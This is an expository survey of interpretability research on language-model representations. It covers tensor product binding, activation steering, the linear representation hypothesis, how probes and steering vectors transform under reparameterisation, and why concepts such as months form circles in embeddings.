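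Addition ignores order, so if a model represented a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have the same representation. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In the late 1980s, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation, which multiplies the vector for each item (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role) before adding.

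For example, the list Q, M, Z could have the fillers Q = (1, 0), M = (0, 1) and Z = (1, 1), and the roles first = (1, 0, 0), second = (1, 1, 0) and third = (0, 1, 1). The tensor product of a filler and a role is the grid of all products of their coordinates, here two rows of three numbers. The sum of three such grids, one for each item, represents the list.

| | Q × first | M × second | Z × third | Sum |
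|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |

The numbers of different letters are now mixed, but the same calculations recover any three letters. The third letter is the last column, (1, 1), which is Z. The second is the middle column minus the last, (1, 2) − (1, 1) = (0, 1), which is M. The first is the first column minus the second plus the third, (1, 0), which is Q. The reversed list Z, M, Q has a different sum, with rows (1, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 0), whereas adding the fillers alone gives (2, 2) for both lists.

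We can also replace Z in the list with U = (2, 1) by subtracting the grid for "Z × third" and adding the one for "U × third". The rows become (1, 2, 2) and (1, 2, 1), so the last column is now U. The analogy parallelogram appears here too, since Q M Z minus Q S plus V S equals V M Z.

*RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) fitted sums of this kind to the activations of small networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues extended the method to large language models in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They choose the roles in advance, then fit the filler vectors, the role vectors and a final linear map so that the formula reproduces the network's activations as closely as possible. They then replace the activations with the formula's output and check whether the network still gets the right answer.

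In a small network that reverses lists of letters, the best choice of roles gave at least 99.98% accuracy, while roles that only counted positions from the left gave a poor fit. The main test used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. When researchers replaced the model's activations for the variable parts of the input at every layer, accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

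They also made edits like the one from Z to U. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted "polite" as the object's adjective and added it as the subject's. The model then behaved as if the economists had been polite. The average success rate over 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Role changes worked much less well when the researchers edited only the vector at the moved word, which suggests that the model spreads information about structure over many tokens.

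This is strong evidence that GPT-OSS depends on something very close to a sum of filler-role products, but it doesn't show how the model builds the sum. McCoy and colleagues say they aren't claiming that networks compute tensor products, and they leave open how later layers process the result. Several rival binding schemes are special cases of their formula, so we can't tell from a good fit which one the model uses.

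### Does the model make these vectors itself?

A researcher can insert a vector that works but that the model may never produce itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this for function vectors on two tasks, changing verbs to the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. Like the original method, it compares prompts with correct examples and prompts with shuffled ones. If the function vector recreates what the model does naturally, copying the activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at the layer where the function vector works, should help. The function vector should also still work when it is no longer than the natural difference between the two prompts' activations.

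Neither happened. Copying the activation at one layer gave less than 2% of the improvement from copying it at that layer and all later ones. The function vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Shrinking them to natural size made them about as ineffective as copying the activation at one layer.

One possible explanation is that the model gathers information about the task over many layers, so the later layers still use the shuffled examples after a single natural-sized edit. The experiment would then rule out only a task vector that is complete at one layer. Shih and colleagues also chose settings where strong steering worked well and multiplied the vectors by 15 and 10, whereas Todd and colleagues added theirs at their original size. Still, a function vector's success is clearly weak evidence that the model uses it.

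More than one vector can work. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned a codename for a real thing, such as "City 12345" for London, through a trained vector added to the activations at the codename. An obvious choice for this vector is the difference between the activations for London and for the codename, which works well in early layers. But the trained vectors usually pointed in very different directions from this difference, and retraining from another random start gave different vectors again.

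The evidence for the ordinal vector is stronger, because it is an average of changes the model makes by itself, and Zhou checked that the changes in new lists resemble it. The capital-city vector also came from the model's own computation, though Merullo and colleagues inserted it at several layers at once.

Shih and colleagues made an edit that the model used like a value it had computed itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a puzzle through a series of moves, writing down the state after each one. Then they changed the internal value of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the puzzle, the next state followed from the altered value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they also changed the next move, the result usually changed to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to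 work from rather than a ready-made answer.

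## Concepts as directions, and which geometric facts belong to the network

With the capital-city vector and the ordinal vector, researchers treat something the model represents as a direction in its activations. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions or flat subspaces. Elhage and colleagues popularised the phrase in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 13 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 2023 combined, and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method.

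The survey separates a strong version of the claim, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the months, which form a circle. The weak one has many supporting examples but is so loose that hardly any result could refute it. It is more useful to ask what the claim means for one concept, at one place in one model.

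### Four things that "linear" can mean

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is several related claims. The oldest is that a concept is a displacement from one activation to another, like the step shared by both pairs of words in an analogy. A researcher who adds such a displacement to an activation is using it as a steering vector.

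In another version, a concept is something a linear probe can read. The probe takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights and perhaps adds a constant. Whether this works can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model that learned the board game Othello from records of moves. Linear probes for black and white pieces were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces reached 99%.

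The third version describes the whole activation h as a sum of many features:

h = b + x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_m a_m

Each vector a is the direction for one feature, each x is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Most of the x's are zero for any given text, since a text about cats is rarely also about tax law. Under the superposition hypothesis, the number of features, m, is much larger than the number of coordinates. At most 3,584 directions in Qwen's residual stream can be at right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly so. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to recover the feature directions from the activations.

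A different set of directions might add up to the same activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a partial answer, proving that if texts use features in every combination, any smaller dictionary that reproduces the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some text.

Finally, a concept may occupy a flat subspace of several dimensions. The months form a circle, which requires two coordinates, so no single direction can represent them. They still count as linear in this version because the circle lies in a plane.

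### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

A probe and a steering vector both have one number for each coordinate of the activation, and researchers often use one as the other. Suppose a steering vector and a probe for the same concept are both (1, 1), and we then describe the same activations in new coordinates, where the first coordinate is 3 times as large. The steering vector is a difference between activations, so it becomes (3, 1). The probe has to give the same readings as before, so its first weight must be divided by 3, and it becomes (1/3, 1).

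The probe's reading of the step is 2 before the change and still 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 1 = 2 after it, but the cosine between the two lists has fallen from 1 to 0.6. In general, if h becomes Ah for some invertible matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A. The two rules agree when A is a rotation. If A also scales everything equally, they give the same direction but different lengths. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine therefore depends on a choice of lengths and angles, and Yao and colleagues want researchers to state that choice.

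The direction that represents a feature and the probe that reads it can differ even without a change of coordinates. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation (the activation is a sum of features) from linear accessibility (a dot product can read each feature). They use the features "cat" and "happy" as an example. For illustration, let the direction for "cat" be (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). A text with a "cat" strength of 2 and a "happy" strength of 1 then has the activation (2.6, 0.8). Using the "cat" direction as the probe gives 2.6, which is too high because it includes 0.6 from "happy". The right probe is (1, −0.75), which is at right angles to "happy" and gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.

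### How many features fit in one layer

Leakage of this kind limits superposition. Garg and colleagues ask how many coordinates a layer needs to store m features if at most k are active at once. Classical results show that a multiple of k log(m/k) coordinates is enough if later layers can read the features by any method. Garg and colleagues prove that reading by dot products requires at least a multiple of (k²/log k) log(m/k) coordinates, and that a multiple of k² log m is enough. So doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the coordinates needed for reading by dot products, but less than doubles the number needed if any method is allowed.

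The required number of dimensions grows with the square of the number of active features because their distortions add up. If each active feature can distort the reading of another by up to μ, then k of them can distort it by up to kμ. To keep the total below ε, each distortion must be below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically have cosines of about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k²/ε². The logarithm of m appears because the largest distortion among all pairs of features must also be small.

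By the formula in their proof, about 5,530 coordinates can hold a million directions whose pairwise cosines all lie between -0.1 and 0.1, and twice as many coordinates can hold a trillion. If five features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, four of them together distort the reading of the fifth by at most 0.4. Adding a constant and a nonlinear function to the probe doesn't help much, which matters because an ordinary neuron reads the stream this way.

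Accurate reading requires each feature's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but those directions don't have to be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues take a set of nearly perpendicular unit vectors, add one long vector to all the feature directions, and add a different one, perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. If the added vectors have length 3, any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, and each feature has a cosine of about 0.1 with its own probe. Given enough coordinates, the readings are still accurate. This can't happen if all the feature directions and probes have lengths close to 1, so the view that unrelated concepts are perpendicular depends on an assumption about length.

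### A formal definition and a causal inner product

The best-known formal version of the hypothesis, from Park, Choe and Veitch's *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023), concerns the model's last step. The model computes a vector λ from the text so far, and each possible next word y has a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to e^(λ·γ(y)).

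In this account, a concept is anything that can change on its own, such as male to female. Word pairs like "king" and "queen" differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable.

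A vector γ_W represents the concept W among the words if, for every pair, the difference between the two word vectors is a positive multiple of γ_W. The formula for the probabilities then gives

log [ P(queen) / P(king) ] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ · γ_W

where α is a positive number that depends on the pair. So γ_W is a probe, because its dot product with λ gives the odds of "queen" over "king".

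Park and colleagues define a second vector, λ_W, from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Switching from one text to the other should change the odds of W but not of any concept separable from it. If the difference between the two text vectors is always a positive multiple of λ_W, then λ_W represents the concept among the texts. It can be used as a steering vector, because adding it to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but does not change the odds of "King" over "king".

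Ordinary cosines between such vectors can mislead, because training depends on the vectors only through the products λ · γ(y). If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by A⁻ᵀ, all the probabilities stay the same. But the cosine between the word directions for gender and for French could have almost any value, depending on A.

Park and colleagues therefore choose a different inner product, one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They assume that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells us almost nothing about whether it is masculine or feminine. This narrows down the candidates, and they use the simplest:

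⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which describes how widely the vocabulary spreads in each direction. The formula in effect measures every direction in units of that spread, so stretching a coordinate by a factor of 3 also triples the spread along it and leaves the result unchanged. The formula also turns a probe into a steering vector, since λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W. Park and colleagues admit that their conditions leave as many free parameters as there are coordinates, and that they have no principle for choosing the values.

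They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. All had a consistent direction except the relation of a thing to its part, such as bus and seats. Most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. When they added enough of the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", the top prediction changed from "king" to "queen". Ordinary cosine also worked passably in LLaMA-2, though under it the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, cosine failed to capture the meanings, while the causal inner product still worked.

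*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this kind of perpendicularity turns up practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. Random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues note that evening out the spread of the vectors, as the causal inner product does, can also make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular. So the right angles are weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The steering results, which don't depend on the right angles, are more convincing.

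Lee and colleagues also point out that the theory covers only the last layer, so it can't justify claims about the middle of a network. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) treats a concept like "bird" as the region where the scores for several attributes, such as having feathers and laying eggs, all exceed a threshold.

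### Cosine similarity in recommender systems

The same freedom exists in a simpler kind of model. A recommender system learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts the user's interest in the film from the dot product of the two vectors. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that stretching any coordinate of the film vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the user vectors by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. In an extreme case, with as many coordinates as films, a suitable stretch makes the cosine between any two different films zero.

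The stretch is arbitrary if training penalizes large predictions, but the cosines are unique if it penalizes large values in the user vectors and film vectors separately, as weight decay does in deep learning. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the cosines are then good measures of similarity. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026), recommends forcing all the vectors to length one during training. Doing so afterwards is too late, because the arbitrary stretch has already affected the angles.

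Word2vec has the same form, since its predictions depend only on w · c, the dot product of a word vector and a context vector. Stretching one coordinate of every w and shrinking that coordinate of every c by the same factor would not change the predictions. If king − man + woman equaled queen exactly, it still would afterward, but if the match was only approximate, the word with the highest cosine similarity to the result could change.

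### Rewriting the weights

Yao and colleagues turn this into a test for any network. Suppose we change a network's weights without changing its output for any input. If a geometric quantity changes as a result, it depends on the particular weights and isn't a property of the function the network computes.

Attention scores, which are dot products of queries and keys, are a simple example. Two queries might be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a key might be (2, 1). We can rewrite the weights to make every query's first coordinate 3 times as large and every key's first coordinate a third as large.

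| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First query | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second query | (1, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Key | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1) |
| Score of the key with the first query | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Score of the key with the second query | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Cosine between the queries | 0 | (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 |

The same cancellation happens for every key, so all the attention scores and everything the model computes from them stay the same. But the angle between the two queries has changed from 90 degrees to 37.

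Most current models restrict these rewritings slightly because they use rotary position embedding, which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. A rewriting must stretch both coordinates of a pair equally, though it can stretch different pairs by different amounts. The example still works if its two coordinates belong to different pairs. In models like Llama 3.1, several query heads share one key head, so those query heads must all use the same stretch.

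KeyDiff saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines with other keys. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that it performs well, but it could discard different tokens in two versions of a model with identical outputs. They suggest measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other. That measure is the same in both versions.

### Why angles in the residual stream survive

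The rewriting of queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream, so it is no objection to measuring angles there. That leaves open whether some other rewriting could stretch the stream itself. In Llama and Qwen, each attention or feed-forward part begins with RMSNorm, which rescales the stream vector to a standard length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that models with this operation still allow the rotations that Elhage and colleagues described, because rotation doesn't change lengths.

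Stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different vectors by different factors. The vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) have lengths 1.41 and 2. Stretching the first coordinate by a factor of 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (6, 0), with lengths 3.16 and 6. RMSNorm now divides the first vector by a number 2.24 times as large as before, and the second by a number 3 times as large. The weights that follow are the same for both vectors, so they can't correct for the difference.

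Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, found that if the RMSNorm gains stay in place, the only coordinate changes that preserve the network's outputs are reorderings and sign flips. Folding the gains into the neighbouring weights allows any rotation again. When Sweeney reordered the coordinates and flipped their signs at random, Llama-3.1-8B's outputs changed by no more than rounding error. In a related test, steering vectors worked as before once converted to the new coordinates, but their ten top coordinates no longer overlapped with the original ten.

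Sweeney's theorem covers only rewritings that respect the normalisation, not every network that computes the same function. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a network that computes the same function but has an extra multiplier after each layer, which can give the stream any length at any depth. This is a reason to be wary of comparing lengths between layers, although the architecture isn't quite the same.

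The word vectors in the final matrix are less constrained. Unless the model also uses them as its input embeddings, we can stretch one coordinate of all of them and reduce the last RMSNorm's gain on that coordinate to match, without changing the model's output. Park and colleagues' worry about cosines therefore applies to these vectors in real transformers, at least for stretches of single coordinates.

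| Place | What can change without affecting the output | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Individual coordinates | Lengths, angles and shapes within a layer |
| Queries and keys | Lengths, angles and principal components | Attention scores, and which subspaces contain which |
| Values | Lengths and angles | What the head adds to the stream |
| Gated neurons | The size of one neuron's activation relative to another's | What each neuron adds to the stream |
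| Word vectors in the final matrix | Lengths and angles, if the model doesn't reuse them as embeddings | The scores for the next word, and parallelograms |

### How much of the reported geometry is at risk

Yao and colleagues list 19 common kinds of measurement on activations. Only four survive every invertible change of coordinates: the number of dimensions a set of points spans, the subspace it spans, how subspaces overlap, and one method of comparing two networks. Nine others depend on angles or ratios of distances, including cosine similarity, nearest neighbours and the subspaces PCA finds. Five depend on absolute lengths, such as the size of a steering push, and the last depends on the individual coordinates of a sparse autoencoder. None of the four versions of the hypothesis depends on lengths or angles, but most of the evidence for them comes from measurements that do.

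Stretching preserves more of these shapes than this count suggests. If we stretch the plane that contains the circle of months, the circle becomes an ellipse, with the months still in calendar order. Points in order along a line also stay in order. But the months would no longer be equally spaced at 30 degrees, and PCA might pick a different plane to draw. Researchers who find a circle of keys should therefore claim only that the keys form a closed loop in a plane, unless they can say why the angles matter.

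Most of the evidence from language models so far comes from the residual stream, where the objection is weak. For example, Zhou's cosines for the ordinal vector would not change under any of the rewritings that Sweeney allows.

One reply to Yao and colleagues is that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its geometry is a fact about that model even if other weights could have done the same job. They accept this, but argue that anyone who claims more has to show that the geometry is stable when training starts from a different random seed. Researchers rarely show this. I think facts about the geometry of one model may be enough for someone who only wants to monitor that model in deployment.

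A more awkward problem is that a function doesn't determine the algorithm that computes it either. A table of months and a dial give the same answers, and researchers want to know which one a network uses. The test is still useful here because rewriting the queries and keys preserves every attention score and every vector that the head adds to the stream, not just the final answers. It would be odd to call the result a different algorithm, so the angle between two queries can't explain how the head works.

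## Circles and curves, and why training produces them

Researchers have found circles, curves and maps in activations. Engels and colleagues found that the language model Mistral 7B represents the months and the days of the week on circles. In GPT-2, they found the years from 1900 to 1999 on a curve that bends back and forth through several dimensions. Numbers lie on something like a helix. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from Llama 2, which gave them a rough map of the world.

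*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circles, curves and maps to a single property of text. In separate work, largely the same group derived word analogies from attributes with two values, such as royal or not royal. In this paper, the attribute is a position on a scale, such as the time of year.

### A table that depends only on the gap

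The property is that how often two months appear near each other, compared with chance, depends only on the number of months between them. March and April are about as closely associated as October and November. In symbols,

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × C(gap between i and j)

where C is some function of the gap. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both months forward by the same amount changes nothing. They checked it in 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, where the association between months falls off roughly exponentially as the gap grows. They measure association with a close relative of PMI that is easier to approximate. For a pair of words that occur together 1.28 times as often as chance predicts, PMI is 0.247 and their measure is 0.246.

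We can find the shape from the eigenvectors of this table. Multiplying a table with twelve rows and twelve columns by a list of twelve numbers gives another list of twelve numbers. For certain lists, the result is the same list multiplied by a constant. Such a list is an eigenvector of the table, and the constant is its eigenvalue. Word2vec in effect compresses the table of associations, and the best compression into d coordinates uses the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

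### The twelve months worked out

Suppose the association between two months is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance, going the shorter way round the year. January's row in the table is then

1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

February's row is the same list moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front, and each later month's row moves it one place further. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

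Now multiply the table by a wave that goes through one cycle a year, with the value cos(30° × m) for month number m. The months k places before and k places after month m have the same association with it, and their values on the wave add up to

cos(30°(m + k)) + cos(30°(m − k)) = 2 cos(30°k) cos(30°m)

Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°m), so the total is also a multiple of cos(30°m), and the wave is an eigenvector. Its eigenvalue is

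1 + 2 (½ cos 30° + ¼ cos 60° + ⅛ cos 90° + 1/16 cos 120° + 1/32 cos 150°) + 1/64 cos 180° = 1.98

The argument uses only the symmetry, so it works for any function of the gap and for waves with two or more cycles a year. Every wave except the constant one and the fastest one also has a sine version with the same eigenvalue. Slow waves have larger eigenvalues here because neighbouring months have similar values and their contributions add up, while on a fast wave neighbours have opposite signs and their contributions largely cancel.

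| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Number of coordinates | Share of variance after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1.98 | 2 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 0.33 | 1 | 4% |

The constant wave gives every month the same coordinate. It disappears when PCA centres the data, that is, subtracts the average vector. The position of month m is then

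(0.575 cos 30°m, 0.575 sin 30°m, 0.405 cos 60°m, 0.405 sin 60°m, …)

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows this circle. The third coordinate is highest in June and December and lowest in March and September, so it bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle in real embeddings and named the plots "Calendar Pringles", after the crisps.

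The circle is thus the largest single part of the shape, but in this example it holds less than half of the variance. Its share depends on the numbers on the diagonal, which measure how strongly each month is associated with itself. In the Wikipedia table, these numbers don't fit the exponential curve. Adding 1 to each of them would raise every eigenvalue by 1, which would keep the waves in the same order but reduce the circle's share of the variance.

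### Years and maps

Years don't wrap around, so their table of associations isn't circulant. For associations that fall off exponentially, Karkada and colleagues could still work out the eigenvectors exactly. These are again waves, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles between the first year and the last. The slowest wave goes from one extreme to the other over the whole period and the next slowest turns back halfway, so plotting one against the other gives an open horseshoe, and the faster waves add the ripples.

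US states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula gives the eigenvectors of their association matrix. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the association between any two of the 48 contiguous states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, like broad waves.

This also explains why a linear probe can read a date or a location from such vectors. The probe takes a weighted sum of waves, which can approximate the straight line it needs to output the year. The theory gives an upper limit on the probe's squared error. For a scale such as time, doubling the number of coordinates roughly halves this limit, while for a map, halving it takes about four times as many coordinates.

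### How well the predictions match

For months and years, the theory's only free parameter that affects the shape is the rate at which association falls off. Karkada and colleagues set it from the word counts rather than from the embeddings, so a match with the embeddings isn't guaranteed. The predicted curves closely resemble those of embeddings trained on Wikipedia and of activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The comparison is mostly by eye, but it covers the waves' frequencies and relative sizes as well as the overall shape.

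The theory doesn't predict the absolute sizes. It assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the table for the whole Wikipedia vocabulary has about as many negative ones as positive ones. Stretching the word vectors and shrinking the context vectors to match also leaves the dot products between them unchanged, so Karkada and colleagues assume that the two sets start training as rotated copies of each other, which keeps their proportions equal throughout. The statistics of the text therefore determine the dot products, but whether the word vectors form a circle or an ellipse also depends on how training starts.

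The other mismatches have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about them that those years aren't interchangeable with others. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they choose the plane for the word embeddings. In Gemma, the prompt "The month of the year is May" removes the ambiguity, and the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations.

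The evidence from maps is weaker. The researchers picked the map model's two parameters by eye, and they dropped Gemma's largest component because it mostly separated states whose names have two tokens from the rest.

### Removing the months' links to each other

Karkada and colleagues then set the association between every pair of months to its chance value, so the table no longer directly showed which months are neighbours. Embeddings with 1,000 coordinates still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the original associations.

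Information about the order of the months comes from the other words in the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and for "beach" it is the reverse. Two months with similar associations to hundreds of seasonal words get similar vectors. Embeddings built from only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words still put the months in order. They did not when the seasonal words were replaced with the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season.

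With a coordinate for each of the 25,000 words, the embeddings could reproduce the table exactly, including the blanks. Compressed to 1,000 coordinates, they keep only patterns that run through much of the table, such as the season. In the theory, the eigenvalue of a seasonal wave grows with the number of seasonal words, while the deleted part stays at 144 entries out of 625 million. The analogies survived a similar deletion for much the same reason.

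### When a curve must have the shape of its concept

Karkada and colleagues start from the text, while Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the concept and ask what its representation must look like. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the days of the year. They assume that a model gives different values different vectors, and that a small change in the value makes only a small change in the vector. If the set of values is also closed and bounded, the vectors must form a shape with the same topology as the concept, meaning that either can be bent and stretched into the other without cutting or gluing.

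A model that puts the days of the year on an open line has to give 31 December and 1 January very different vectors, which breaks the second assumption. If the line doubles back to bring them together, other dates end up sharing a vector, which breaks the first. A closed loop gives every date its own vector and keeps neighbouring dates close together.

The result restates a standard theorem, so its value depends on whether the two assumptions hold. It applies to the twelve months only if we treat them as samples from a continuous year, because any twelve separate points have the same topology.

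Modell and colleagues tested this on dates and colours in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on years in GPT-2. Dates and colours formed loops, with the colours in the order of the colour wheel. The order of the years along their curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. Modell and colleagues also showed that the circles of months and weekdays in Mistral, which look fairly flat in the plots by Engels and colleagues, bend a good deal in a third dimension.

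Topology doesn't determine distances, so Modell and colleagues added the assumption that the cosine similarity between the representations of two nearby values depends only on the distance between the values. Lengths along the curve should then be proportional to distances in the concept. This held well for dates, with a correlation of 0.97, and less clearly for colours. For calendar years, it failed until they replaced each year with log(2019 − year), which gave a correlation of 0.99 (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On that scale, the step from 1900 to 1910 has a length of log(119/109), or 0.09, and the step from 1989 to 1999 has a length of log(30/20), or 0.41. They chose the logarithm after the ordinary scale had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Stretching recent decades also breaks the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume for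 calendar years. The symmetry is probably only approximate, and how approximate may depend on the model and the period.

### Waves that PCA finds almost everywhere

PCA can produce waves from random data. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, applied it to a path of 1,000 steps in random directions through a 10,000-dimensional space. The path has no overall shape, since nearly every step is almost at right angles to all the others. But the first principal component was half a cosine wave, the second was a full one, and plotting one against the other gave a smooth arch. In the limit of a long walk, component k accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second.

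As with the months, the similarity between two points on the path depends mainly on how many steps separate them, so the table of similarities is nearly circulant and its eigenvectors are nearly waves. If the path returned to its starting point, its PCA projection would be a circle.

Maxwell Shinn called the waves that PCA produces from data without any oscillation "phantom oscillations". Smooth data can produce them, and Dyer and Kording explain that signals of limited duration can too, if they are shifted in time relative to one another. According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies account for more variance. The paper argues that a network trained on nuclear physics had learned more than this pattern, since its vectors for proton numbers also separated even numbers from odd ones.

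Karkada and colleagues predict exactly that signature for months and years. I don't think this makes their circle an artifact of PCA, since the table of dot products, which doesn't use PCA, also shows that neighbouring months are similar.

### A shape without an operation

Word2vec forms the circle of months entirely from word counts. It doesn't use the circle for calendar arithmetic, just as it doesn't add and subtract words. A circle in a language model could have the same origin, so finding one is no evidence that the model computes dates by moving around it.

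The same caution applies to the maps. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried to predict the coordinates of Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places from ordinary word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. These explained 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude, compared with 88% to 91% for Llama 2. Still without a language model, vectors for each particular place, rather than for the words in its name, explained 79%.

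Llama 2 is clearly better, but much of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the places in the correct country would account for at least 96%. When Barenholtz trained the probes on all continents but one and tested them on the missing one, every kind of vector did worse than a single constant guess, so the probes had not found coordinates that extend to new parts of the world. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) adds that text embeddings appear to represent longitude non-linearly, which would make sense because longitude wraps around the globe.

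A model's embeddings can even contain a wave when a linear probe can't recover the information the wave seems to carry. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They found waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, known as Fourier features, in every kind of model they examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. The wave that repeats every 10 numbers seems to carry a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a linear probe for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer and 29 on word2vec. It was at chance on an LSTM, an older kind of network, although the LSTM's wave was stronger than the transformer's.

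A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Each two-digit number sits on a line at its last digit plus B times its first digit. If B is 0.01, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3.01 and 3.09, well away from those ending in 4. If B is 1, then 13, 22 and 31 all lie at 4, and no probe can recover their last digits from their position. The part of the position that repeats every ten numbers is equally strong in both cases. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays can fail this way.

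### Why the symmetry may still be useful

Later layers can still use a shape that comes from text statistics, and its symmetry may be what makes it useful. Moving every month forward by one leaves the table of associations unchanged. In the embeddings, the same move is a turn of 30° in the plane of the first wave, 60° in the plane of the second, and so on, so one fixed matrix takes every month to the next. No matrix that preserves lengths could do this if the association fell off faster in winter than in summer. A network with later layers could learn to apply the fixed matrix to compute "one month later" for any month.

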